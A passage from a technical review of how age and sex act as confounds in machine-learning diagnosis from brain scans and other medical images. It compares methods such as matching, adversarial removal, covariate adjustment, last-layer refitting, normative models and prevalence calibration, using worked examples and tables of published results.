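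Recognising sex in people without Alzheimer's disease is a task with reliable labels. On this task, MUCRAN was right on 85.7% of all scans and the baseline on 81.7%. A third network, trained to predict the confounds rather than remove them, reached 85.3%, so most of MUCRAN's gain did not depend on removing them.

The group's next study, *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (Leming and Im, 2025), combined removal with matching. Its network can take up to 14 images of one person and was trained on 183,018 images from 11,015 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Adversarial training removed age, sex and technical details such as the type of scan from the image features. The training batches were age-matched and repeatedly resampled so that no one was permanently excluded. The network then received the person's age as a number, so estimating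 age from the image would have helped it little.

On images from other hospitals that resembled the training data, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease, a rare dementia, to 0.94 for mild cognitive impairment, but it was close to chance for multiple sclerosis and epilepsy. The test patients were not matched. Those with mild cognitive impairment averaged 72 years and those without dementia 42, so age alone would give a high score. Leming and Im therefore trained a random forest on only age, sex, ethnicity and scan type. Its AUROC was 0.28 lower than the network's for Lewy body dementia, 0.22 lower for Pick's disease and 0.15 lower for vascular dementia. These margins are large, but the test set had only 26, 9 and 58 patients with these conditions, respectively. The network used both remedies together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

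After the removal, the network did poorly when it had only a CT or PET scan. Leming and Im think this was partly because few patients had such scans, and having one was probably a sign of neurological disease. Training the network not to use the type of scan may have made it worse at reading CT and PET scans.

### Splitting the features

A network can store age separately instead of deleting it from the features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' network, MedIDL, has one set of features for the disease, one for covariates and one for other differences between people. Training gives people of similar age, or of the same sex or site, similar covariate features. A decoder must reconstruct the input from all three sets, which discourages the network from discarding information.

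Zhang and colleagues tested MedIDL on seven datasets, six of them brain scans, and it was more accurate than every competing method on all seven. On structural scans from ADNI, it distinguished mild cognitive impairment from normal cognition with 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the next best network. Regressing out the covariates first hardly changed the competing methods' scores. MedIDL's higher scores are weak evidence that it removed the shortcut, because they come from five-fold cross-validation, where removing a useful shortcut should, if anything, lower the score. On the ADHD-200 collection, MedIDL's accuracy was 65.2%, close to the 64.2% that Brown and colleagues would have got on their selection of that collection by calling everyone healthy.

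*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* tested such methods under changed conditions on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans, but not on brain scans. In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confound was the patient's sex. 95% of the training images fitted a pattern in which one sex had fluid and the other did not. The confound was an artificial filter in the retinal scans and stroke thickness in the digits.

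The benchmark compared adversarial training with networks that keep the diagnosis and the confound in separate features and penalise statistical dependence between them. The penalty used distance correlation, mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy. The researchers also tested rebalancing, by copying images with rare combinations of sex and diagnosis, both alone and together with each method. The table gives AUROCs, except for the fourth column, which shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the diagnostic features on a test set where chance is 50%.

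| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, link reversed | Sex recovered, X-rays | Retina, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
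| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 |
| Mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did about as well as anything else. The difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is far smaller than the variation between training runs (0.03 to 0.05). This is encouraging for rebalancing, which hardly affected Rao and colleagues' linear models. Those models had far more features than training examples, whereas these networks trained on many thousands of images. Combining distance correlation with rebalancing gave a real advantage only on the retinal scans. The mutual-information method matched it without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with three.

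After rebalancing, sex could still be predicted from the diagnostic features with 67% accuracy, but diagnostic performance barely dropped when the link between sex and diagnosis reversed. The network had largely stopped using sex, so removing every trace of it seems unnecessary for a robust diagnosis.

Adversarial training did less well on the X-rays, perhaps because its confound predictor was trained on both healthy and ill patients. When sex and fluid go together in 95% of images, making sex unpredictable also removes signs of fluid. Rebalancing the data beforehand weakens that link, which would explain why it helped. The benchmark did not include CF-Net, which was designed to avoid the problem by training the confound predictor on one class.

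These gains depend on a strong link between the confound and the label in the training data. When the researchers varied its strength, the methods helped little on the digits until about 85% of the images with the confound also had the matching label, and on the retinal scans until about 90%. On the X-rays, where the confound was sex, several methods helped at 70% to 85%. In the ADNI sample described earlier, the link between sex and diagnosis was much weaker than at any of these levels.

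## Can a model that includes age and sex as covariates keep all the data?

Matching excludes people from the sample, and removing age from a network's features can also remove signs of the disorder. Epidemiologists usually avoid both problems by putting age and sex into a regression with the variable of interest and estimating all the effects together. This accounts for age's share of the diagnosis without excluding anyone. The same approach is harder with a deep network, because a network that is given a person's age can also infer it from the scan.

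### Age and sex as extra inputs

The simplest way to include age and sex is to give them to the network as numbers along with the scan. This does not weaken an age shortcut and can strengthen it. In the invented study, adding age to the hippocampus raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, but the classifier that used both reached only 50% in a clinic without an age gap. Cross-validation within the study would favour the classifier with age, and the extra ten points would look like a benefit of combining scans with demographic data.

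Yan, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *HDGNN-Mamba2*, classified functional brain scans of 282 people with depression and 251 controls from a single site. Their network turns each scan into features, then links people of the same sex, or of similar age or schooling, so that linked people's features influence one another. Its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 80.3% without the links. They take this gain as proof that demographic data are valuable, and argue that a deep network can absorb such data directly, whereas older methods have to regress out the differences between groups first.

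The two groups had almost the same average age (39 and 40) and the same share of men (35%), but the controls averaged 13.0 years of education and the patients 10.8. If years of education follow a bell curve in each group, education alone would give an AUROC of about 0.66. Some of the gain could therefore come from whom the site happened to recruit. Yan and colleagues list education as a possible confound.

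Other results in the study make it doubtful that the demographic data helped at all. Adding age to sex raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and adding education instead raised it by only 0.4, although education was the covariate that differed between the groups. The links also depended partly on how similar people's brain features were, and without that component accuracy was 79.5%, slightly below the version with no links. Accuracy varied by about five points from fold to fold, so chance may explain much of the difference.

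*MAC-Net* (Rahman, Orka and colleagues, 2026) predicts children's scores on cognitive tests, not a disorder, from functional scans taken during tasks. The covariates (age, sex, scanner, head size and head motion) enter only at the network's last layer, which combines them with the scan features in a weighted sum. Among 6,500 children, the network accounted for 27.7% of the variation in total cognitive score, and the best model with covariates alone accounted for 17.8%. The difference of about ten percentage points is a fairer measure of what the scans contribute than the full 27.7%.

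The early layers can still learn to recognise sex from the scan even though the last layer also receives sex as a number, because one training error drives both parts of the network and nothing in that error prevents this. Rahman and colleagues' claim that this design forces the early layers to concentrate on brain activity is therefore too strong.

### Similar performance in every group

Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, report more encouraging results with demographic inputs. They used measurements from structural scans in three large collections, one each for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism. The AUROCs of a plain three-layer network differed clearly between men and women and between age groups. They then handled missing and skewed values more carefully, searched systematically for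 good training settings, and combined many kinds of model in an ensemble.

| Model | Alzheimer's disease | Schizophrenia | Autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, scans only | 0.924 | 0.806 | 0.572 |
| Same kind of network, careful training | 0.924 | 0.762 | 0.565 |
| Ensemble, scans only | 0.935 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Ensemble, scans plus demographic, clinical, genetic and cognitive data | 0.968 | 0.866 | 0.663 |

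With either ensemble, the AUROC did not differ significantly (at the 0.01 level) between sexes, age groups, racial groups or contributing studies for any of the three disorders.

Similar AUROCs across groups are a good sign for fairness, but they are weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts. In the invented study, the age rule uses nothing except age, yet its AUROC is 0.5 both among people over 65 and among everyone else. The statistical test could also easily miss a difference, because it compared results from only five test sets. For the carefully trained network and Alzheimer's disease, the difference between the sexes had a p-value of 0.086, but its effect size (Cohen's *f*) was 0.69, and 0.4 is conventionally considered large.

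The higher scores in the last row cannot be attributed to age and sex either, because the additional data included scores from cognitive tests, which doctors use to diagnose Alzheimer's disease.

Wang and colleagues stress in *Reply to Holm et al.* (2023) that careful training reduces bias but does not eliminate it. *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that head motion, head shape and sex were still consistently related to prediction errors in three collections of brain scans. Its models predicted behaviour, not disorders, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

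### Adjusting a finished score

Researchers can also train the classifier without the covariates and add them afterwards. Jiang, Brianceau and colleagues (2026) did this with structural scans from UK Biobank in *Applying machine-learning and deep-learning to predict depression from brain MRI*. They matched four controls to each patient on age, sex, ancestry, smoking and body mass index, then trained a linear model and a 3D ResNet on 987 people with depression and 3,934 controls. On another 483 patients and 1,939 matched controls, the linear model had an AUROC of 0.57 and the ResNet 0.53.

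They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts depression from the classifier's score and the covariates. With the covariates held fixed, each increase of one standard deviation in the linear model's score was associated with 28% higher odds of depression (95% interval 15% to 43%). So the score contains some information about depression that age and sex do not.

Adjusting for age and sex in the regression doesn't change the network's score. If a network trained on unmatched people gave older-looking brains higher scores, it would still do so in the clinic, whatever association remained after adjustment. A score can also have a significant odds ratio and still classify poorly, as the AUROC of 0.57 shows. Jiang and colleagues had already excluded most of their controls by matching, using fewer than 6,000 of the 27,741 who were screened.

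### What a scan-only network learns

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, build the covariates into the network's last layer and change how that layer is trained. They argue that shortcut learning is the same problem as omitted variable bias in regression. If a regression model leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is related to a variable in the model, the estimated effect of the included variable contains some of the missing variable's effect.

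They assume that the average outcome for people with a given scan and given covariates is a sum,

β₀ + f(scan) + k(covariates),

where β₀ is a constant, f is the direct effect of the scan and k is the direct effect of the covariates. A network trained on scans alone with unlimited data then learns

f(scan) + E[k(covariates) | scan],

apart from the constant. The second term is the bias. It is the average covariate effect among people with that scan, or in other words the part of the covariate's effect that the scan can predict. If the scan reveals nothing about age, the term is the same for everyone and does no harm. If the scan reveals age exactly, the network absorbs the whole effect of age.

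Suppose the outcome is a symptom score, to which a small hippocampus adds 10 points. Being over 65 adds 20 points, but only because the study recruited its older participants from a hospital ward. As in the invented study, 62% of people with a small hippocampus are over 65, compared with 38% of the others. A network given only hippocampal size predicts 10 + 0.62 × 20 = 22.4 points for people with a small hippocampus and 0.38 × 20 = 7.6 for everyone else. Of the 14.8-point difference, 4.8 points come from age. More scans would not help, because 14.8 is the true average difference between the two groups, and the network was trained to predict those averages.

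For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the same bias arises in the score that the network converts into a probability.

### Direct, mediated and residual effects

Some of the scan's own effect also varies with age. In the example, the 10 points for a small hippocampus average 6.2 points among people over 65 and 3.8 among younger people, because small hippocampi are more common in the older group. Pfeuffer and colleagues call this average the mediated part of the scan's effect and the remainder the residual part. The mediated part does not bias the network, because it reflects a real difference between older and younger brains that is relevant to the outcome.

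| Points for | Over 65, small hippocampus | Over 65, normal | 65 or under, small hippocampus | 65 or under, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the scan | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Mediated part | 6.2 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Residual part | 3.8 | −6.2 | 6.2 | −3.8 |
| Scan-only network | 22.4 | 7.6 | 22.4 | 7.6 |
| Scan-only network, age regressed out | 5.6 | −9.2 | 9.2 | −5.6 |

The table shows why removing the correlation between predictions and age can fail to give the intended prediction. Any prediction unrelated to age lacks the mediated part, so at best it captures the residual part, which ranks an old person with a small hippocampus below a young one. Confound regression fitted to everyone produced the same ranking in the invented study.

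Regressing age out of a finished network's predictions doesn't even recover the residual part. It shifts every prediction in an age group by the same amount, so the gap between a small and a normal hippocampus stays at 14.8 points within each group, when it should be 10. This removes the correlation between the predictions and age but leaves the bias.

Adversarial training avoids that bias because age is never available for predicting the outcome. But the network must compute the residual part from the scan, and that part depends on the person's age. If the scan shows age only roughly, the network can't subtract the right amount. In the extreme case where the network's input is just the hippocampus, the only prediction unrelated to age is the same number for everybody, so the network has to ignore the hippocampus.

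Pfeuffer and colleagues include Zhao and colleagues' network, CF-Net, among the methods they criticise. But the proof concerns predictions that are unrelated to age across the whole sample, and CF-Net removes the relationship with age only among controls. Pfeuffer and colleagues' comparison on brain scans does not include adversarial training, so it can't show whether their criticism applies to CF-Net.

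### Two effects that can trade places

Including age in the model solves the problem only if training can separate the effect of age from the effect of the scan. If a person's age can be predicted exactly from the scan, the model can move any part of the age effect from the age term to the scan term without changing its predictions. This is called concurvity, the nonlinear version of the problem that two nearly identical variables cause in an ordinary regression.

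Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If ρ is the strongest correlation between anything computable from the scan and anything computable from the covariates, then

error in the scan's effect ≤ prediction error / (1 − ρ²),

where both errors are mean squares and the prediction error leaves out unavoidable noise. Juglan and colleagues' best network estimated age in UK Biobank with an average error of 2.7 years, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 and a factor of at least five. For sex, which Schulz and colleagues' network identified with 98.9% accuracy in the same collection, the factor exceeds 20. A model could predict the diagnosis well and still badly misjudge how much of it to credit to the scan and how much to sex. Pfeuffer and colleagues controlled only for age in their experiment on brain scans.

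Large networks have this problem even when the scan and the covariate are unrelated. With millions of adjustable weights, a network can memorise the ages of its training participants and reproduce the age effect for those people. Training everything together, as Rahman and colleagues did, has this weakness.

### Refitting the last layer

The remedy is to leave the large network alone and estimate the age effect in a much smaller model.

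1. Train a network on scans alone, using one part of the training participants. It will pick up the age shortcut.
2. Freeze everything but the last layer. Pass the scans of the remaining participants through the frozen layers to get a list of features, *h*, for each person.
3. Fit a new last layer to these people, with their ages included: score = *w* · *h* + *k*(age) + *b*. A ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared feature weights to the error, keeps the weights small. Choose λ by how well the model does on validation data.
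4. Swap the parts, repeat the procedure and average the resulting models, so that everyone contributes to both stages.
5. To classify a new person, compute the model's probability with that person's scan and each age in the training sample in turn, then average the probabilities.

Using different people in steps 1 and 3 matters because a network overfits the people it was trained on. Their features already account for most of their labels, leaving too little for age to explain. The penalty matters because the last layer may have nearly as many weights as there are people to fit them to.

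Step 5 keeps the age gap out of the final diagnosis. Suppose the model fitted to the invented study uses age and the hippocampus. It gives a person with a small hippocampus a 90% chance of being a patient if they are over 65 and a 37% chance if not, for an average of 64%. For a normal hippocampus, the average is 36%. The classifier therefore labels everyone with a small hippocampus a patient, whatever their age. It is right 70% of the time in every clinic, and its training used all 2,000 people. Researchers can also average over the ages of the patients in the clinic where they plan to use the classifier.

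Pfeuffer and colleagues first tested the method on simulated images, where they knew the true effects. Each image had three areas of varying brightness. One area followed the covariate, one affected the outcome, and one did both. With a scan-only network, the error in the estimated effect of the image levelled off as the training set grew, and it stayed higher when the covariate's effect was stronger. With the refitted layer, the error kept shrinking however strong that effect was. The estimate converged more slowly as they added covariates, and it failed when the covariate could be predicted perfectly from the image.

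### A test with a manufactured age gap

For the test on real scans, Pfeuffer and colleagues trained models to recognise heavy drinkers from structural MRI, using UK Biobank data with 14,617 people in the training set and 4,505 in the test set. They resampled the training data, picking some people more than once, so that heavy drinking was more common among men and, in one version, much less common among older people. In the test data, drinking was related to sex but not to age.

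One of the competing methods was last-layer retraining on balanced groups, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It is based on the idea that an ordinary network learns useful features along with the shortcut but weights them badly. After normal training, researchers freeze the features and fit a new last layer to a small set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. Only the last layer needs matched data, so the rest of the network can learn from everyone. For age, Pfeuffer and colleagues formed ten groups from the two labels and five age bands.

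The table gives AUROCs on the test data. Where a model uses age, the prediction is averaged over ages as in step 5.

| Method | Trained without an age gap | Trained with an age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 0.702 | 0.614 |
| Age as an extra input | 0.708 | 0.612 |
| Age regressed out of the features, last layer refitted | 0.694 | 0.624 |
| Age erased from the features by a linear method (LEACE) | 0.693 | 0.642 |
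| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 0.645 | 0.672 |
| Last layer refitted with age, same people in both stages | 0.691 | 0.635 |
| Last layer refitted with age, separate people | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| Same, two rotations | 0.701 | 0.685 |
| Same, three rotations | 0.710 | 0.686 |

The age gap lowered the scan-only network's performance by 0.088, and the full method recovered about four-fifths of that loss. Adding age as an input recovered none of it. The network could learn the age effect in the part of the model that processes the scan, where averaging over ages can't remove it.

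Averaging is also necessary for the refitted models. When the version with three rotations used each person's real age instead of averaging, its AUROC was 0.560, worse than that of the network that had never received age. This happened because the age effect it had correctly learned did not hold among the test people.

Retraining on balanced groups recovered about two-thirds of the loss. When both methods used one split and no rotation, it scored slightly higher than refitting with age (0.672 against 0.666). The full method's lead therefore seems to come from the rotations, which balanced retraining could presumably use as well. However, balanced retraining was unstable on the data without an age gap, and balancing several covariates would soon leave too few people in each group.

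This experiment gives little evidence about recognising a disorder, because Pfeuffer and colleagues resampled the labels so that sex was the signal to preserve. With the link they chose between sex and the label, a classifier that knew only a person's sex would reach an AUROC of about 0.73 on the test data, so a network could get 0.70 just by recognising men. The test does show that the method can remove the influence of age while keeping a strong signal of another kind. The age gap was also extreme. By a rough calculation, age alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.8 in the confounded training data, compared with 0.58 in the ADNI sample described earlier. Whether the method helps with a real diagnosis and an ordinary age gap is still unknown.

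Retraining the last layer can also leave some of a shortcut in place. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this on photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby and none of the malignant ones did, so they pasted patches into some malignant images for retraining and testing. Accuracy on lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86% for malignant lesions but fell from 94% to 78% for benign ones. Some of the features that kept a large weight responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when it was alone. Changing the last-layer weights cannot separate two signals that share a feature, and the same limit applies to refitting with age.

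### How many people does adjustment keep?

A model that includes age and sex as covariates uses everyone's data, but some people add more information than others. The model estimates the effect of the scan by comparing patients and controls of the same age and sex. In a group with *a* patients and *b* controls, the information about a weak sign of disease is proportional to *ab* / (*a* + *b*), by the usual formula for logistic regression. Summing this over the groups and multiplying by four gives the size of an equally informative sample with equal numbers of patients and controls in every group.

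| Covariates | People kept by matching | Effective people, reweighting | Effective people, adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 800 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Age and sex | 680 | 546 or 884, depending on the target mix | 914 |

In both rows, adjustment gives an effective sample size at least as large as the alternatives do, but far below the 2,000 people in the study. For age alone, it gives exactly the same size as reweighting does. The young controls in OASIS-1 have no patients of the same age to be compared with, so they add little even when the model includes them.

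These figures concern the last layer, but the frozen layers can still learn what brains look like from everyone's scans. The higher figures depend on the scan having the same effect in every group.

### Where the assumptions fail

A model that adds a scan effect to a covariate effect cannot represent a sign of a disorder that changes with age. If the signs of autism reverse between childhood and adulthood, as Benkarim and colleagues suggest, a single scan effect will average the two patterns and may detect neither. Pfeuffer and colleagues leave interactions between scan and covariate effects to future work.

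The model also has to fit the right shape for the age effect. In one simulation, the covariate's true effect was wavy, but the model allowed only a straight line. The image term absorbed the rest of the effect, and more data made this worse because the network got better at predicting the covariate from the image. Replacing the line with a flexible curve solved the problem.

A model cannot adjust for an unrecorded confound, and it only partly adjusts for a badly recorded one. When Pfeuffer and colleagues added noise to the covariate, the bias fell between that of a fully adjusted model and that of an unadjusted one, and more data did not reduce it further. Age and sex are usually recorded, but if someone fills in a missing age with a network's estimate from the scan, that estimate is a noisy covariate.

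Averaging over ages can also discard a legitimate use of age. In the earlier case, a medium hippocampus is normal in an old person and a warning sign in a young one. The fitted model can represent this because its age term shifts the cutoff. Averaging leaves a single cutoff for everyone, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%.

### Normative models

Another way to adjust for covariates is to correct the measurements before they are used in a classifier. A normative model describes how a brain measurement varies among healthy people of each age and sex. *Using Extreme Value Statistics to Reconceptualize Psychopathology as Extreme Deviations from a Normative Reference Model* compares it to paediatric growth charts for height and weight. A patient's hippocampal measurement, for instance, is converted to a deviation score by subtracting the value expected at that age and sex and dividing by the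 normal spread. Confound regression fitted to controls also subtracts the expected value, but a normative model can let the spread change with age.

*Evidence for embracing normative modeling* found many differences between people with schizophrenia and controls in deviation scores, but none in the raw measurements after regressing out site, sex and age, along with head motion for the functional data. The paper compared group averages, so it doesn't show that a classifier would do better with deviation scores.

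*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* used OASIS-3 to test how many healthy people the chart needs, and of what ages. The researchers fitted charts for 167 brain regions to between 5 and 692 healthy people and checked them on others. The charts improved little beyond about 200 people. When the researchers first fitted the charts to 42,747 people from UK Biobank and then adapted them to OASIS-3, about 50 people from OASIS-3 were enough.

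The mix of ages mattered far more than the mix of sexes. Even a ratio of ten men to one woman did little harm, but a sample weighted towards younger people produced charts that set the norm too high for old brains. This made older people look more abnormal than they were, especially patients with Alzheimer's disease. In a study whose patients are older than its controls, such a chart would put the age difference back into scores meant to be free of it.

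Classification accuracy did not reveal the problem. A support vector machine separated patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.86 using the best charts, and it did about as well with charts fitted to only 15 people. The patients were 74 years old on average and the healthy people 68, so age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.71. A classifier trained on poor deviation scores can learn to compensate for errors in the chart, but it can also use any age-dependent errors to tell the groups apart.

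## When should the influence of age and sex be kept?

Matching, confound regression and adversarial training all aim to stop age and sex from influencing a diagnosis. This makes sense when age is a confound, linked to the diagnosis by how participants were recruited. But dementia also becomes more common with age in the general population, and a doctor estimating a patient's risk has no reason to ignore that. How much of the influence to keep depends on whether the classifier is meant to diagnose people in one known population, diagnose people in hospitals its developers have never seen, or help researchers learn what a disorder does to the brain.

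### What a diagnosis loses without age

Suppose half the people who come to a clinic are over 65, and 40% of the older people and 10% of the younger people have dementia. As in the invented study, 70% of people with dementia and 30% of people without it have a small hippocampus, whatever their age. The table gives the chance that a person has dementia.

| | Small hippocampus | Normal hippocampus |
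|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 61% | 22% |
| 65 or under | 21% | 5% |
| Age ignored | 44% | 13% |

A score that ignores age assigns a 44% risk to everyone with a small hippocampus. That is twice the true risk for younger people and well below the true risk for older people.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if a network's features have the same distribution in two groups, the network must label the same share of each group as patients. In this clinic, the error rates among old and young people would then add up to at least 30 percentage points (40 minus 10), even if the scan showed dementia perfectly.

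They contrast this with a weaker requirement, that the features have the same distribution at every age among people with the disorder, and likewise among people without it. Under the weaker requirement, a network can still flag old people more often, because they are ill more often. On five datasets of personal records, such as income and credit data, the stricter requirement lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and the weaker one by at most 0.03.

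The strict requirement did less harm on chest X-rays, where the attribute was sex. It lowered the AUROC by only 0.01, and the gap in error rates between men and women roughly halved instead of growing. However, the removal was incomplete, since a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64. The theory describes perfect removal, which none of the tested methods achieved.

The weaker requirement also has a drawback. If older patients tend to arrive with more advanced disease, making their features match those of younger patients hides a real difference in severity.

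### Signs that ageing and disease share

Ageing and Alzheimer's disease change some of the same brain regions, so removing everything linked to age can also remove signs of the disease. In *Aging as an active player in Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, Garcia Condado, Verdugo Recuero and colleagues (2025) used ADNI scans to rank ten brain volumes, including those of the grey matter and the hippocampus, by how much information each carried about age and about diagnosis. For age, grey matter ranked first and the hippocampus fourth. For distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, the hippocampus ranked first and grey matter second.

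They also trained linear models on healthy people to estimate age from such measurements. The brain-age gap, the difference between a person's estimated and true age, is a popular marker of brain health. The table compares AUROCs for classifiers given the volumes, the volumes and age, or only the gap. Mild cognitive impairment is a milder decline that sometimes progresses to Alzheimer's disease.

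| Groups compared | Volumes | Volumes and age | Brain-age gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, Alzheimer's disease | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Healthy, mild impairment | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Mild impairment, Alzheimer's disease | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Stable, progressing impairment | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Adding age hardly helped, but this is weak evidence about its value in a clinic. The healthy participants were 72 years old on average and those with Alzheimer's disease 75, so ADNI's recruitment had already removed most of the link between age and diagnosis. The differences in the last row are within the variation between folds.

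Models that estimated age more accurately tended to produce gaps that separated the diagnoses less well. This is partly because Garcia Condado and colleagues included memory and thinking tests among the measurements, and doctors use such tests to make the diagnosis. The thickness of the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, is an example without this problem. Cortical thickness was a poorer guide to age than the volumes were, yet entorhinal thickness separated Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing better than the volumes did. Researchers can therefore reduce the influence of age by choosing which measurements to use, without removing anything from them.

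Sharma's matched test provides some evidence that the risk of deleting signs of disease is smaller than it seems. Across twelve combinations of model and diagnosis, deleting age and sex from the features always lowered the AUROC, by up to 0.09. After matching, no remaining loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain every loss.

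That conclusion is less certain than the twelve-out-of-twelve result suggests. When Sharma created a strong overlap by making diseased eyes look older to the model, deletion lowered performance by 0.125 on all patients but by only 0.007 on matched ones, because the classifier recovered much of the lost signal from other features. A real overlap could go undetected for the same reason. Sharma also tested only eye photographs and chest X-rays, and the overlap is probably larger in brain scans of people with dementia.

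### What the scan adds to the patient's record

The main argument for removing age and sex is that a doctor already knows them, so a classifier that mostly estimates age adds little useful information. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) reports that age alone separated Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition only weakly, while a network that uses repeated scans from ADNI still performed strongly when it received no age information.

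A score that already reflects age can also mislead a doctor who doesn't know this and adjusts for age again. In the clinic above, 25% of all visitors have dementia, and an old person with a small hippocampus has a 61% risk. Suppose the classifier reports 61% for such a patient, and the doctor assumes this is the risk for an average visitor with that scan. The doctor then doubles the odds to adjust for the patient's age, which raises the estimate to 76%.

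For diagnosis in a known population, then, age belongs in the final estimate exactly once, and at the clinic's own rates. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that ordinary training fits each group's scores to the share of patients in that group of the training data. The standard correction for a different share is

new odds = old odds × (odds of the disorder in the clinic's group) / (odds in the training group).

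In the invented study, 80% of people over 65 are patients, so a model using age and the hippocampus gives an old person with a small hippocampus a 90% chance of being a patient, or odds of 9.3. Multiplying these odds by (0.4 / 0.6) / (0.8 / 0.2) adjusts for a proportion of 40% instead of 80%. The result is odds of 1.56, which is the correct probability of 61%.

Kina and Petersen adjusted every group to one common rate instead, which removes the shortcut. They trained a network to find collapsed lungs on X-rays in which 75% of people with the condition, but only 25% of those without it, had a chest drain. The adjustment raised the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73 on test images that reversed this pattern and lowered it from nearly 1.00 to 0.73 on images that followed it. The network had evidently learned real signs of the condition as well as the drain.

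The adjustment requires knowing each patient's group, which is not a problem for age and sex. But Kina and Petersen tested it on a cue with two values and on only 100 balanced images from that collection, so it is uncertain how well it works for a continuous variable such as age. The adjustment also cannot help a network that has learned only age.

Removing age from the features helps little when the clinic's patients resemble the training sample. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that such methods have fundamental limits when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

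### Hospitals the developers have not seen

Nobody can correct for a hospital's disease rates without knowing them, so a classifier meant for many hospitals should depend less on age and sex. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Boston and elsewhere. In Boston, the rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several corrections closed this gap with little loss of AUROC.

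The improvement did not reliably carry over to other places. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere. Models whose features held less demographic information were often the fairest in new places. This supports limiting such information, although *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* found that how much demographic information a model encodes is a poor measure of how much it uses.

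Parikh and colleagues' weaker requirement suits this purpose because it can still hold when the disorder becomes more or less common in a group. If scores are unrelated to age among patients and among healthy people, they stay unrelated at a new hospital with more old patients, provided the disorder looks the same there. In their experiment, which used personal records rather than images, the gap in error rates between two groups stayed at 0.05 or less as the outcome became more common in one group than in the other. Under the strict requirement, which is meant to equalize the share of each group labelled positive by the model, the gap between those shares grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

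Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) pursue a less strict version of the same goal in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, with a method that removes only the simple trend with age.

1. Train the network normally for one pass through the data. Measure its error on each image as |*p* − *y*|, where *p* is the predicted probability of disease and *y* is 1 for patients and 0 for others.
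2. Fit a straight line relating error to age, separately for patients and for others. Here, errors fell with age among patients and rose with age among the others, as they would if the network treated looking old as a sign of disease.
3. For the rest of the training, minimise

 *L* + λ(*C*₁β₁² + *C*₀β₀²),

 where *L* is the usual diagnostic error, β₁ and β₀ are the slopes for patients and others in the current batch of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *C*₁ and *C*₀ shrink when the batch covers a narrow range of ages. Images far from the original lines count less.

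The network may still flag more old people when more of them are ill, and it keeps any nonlinear relation to age. Kurian and colleagues trained on increasingly young patients and tested on increasingly old ones. The table shows how much the odds of a positive prediction changed with each decade of age among people with the same true label, averaged over three strengths of this shift.

| Training method | Enlarged heart | Fluid around the lungs |
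|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32% | 18% |
| Adversarial removal of age | 28% | 14% |
| Penalty on the age trend | 21% | 8% |

The penalty lowered the AUROC by only 0.34 and 0.15 percentage points. For enlarged hearts, adversarial removal reduced the change per decade to 22% when no age shift was added. But at the strongest shift the change was 32%, the same as with no correction.

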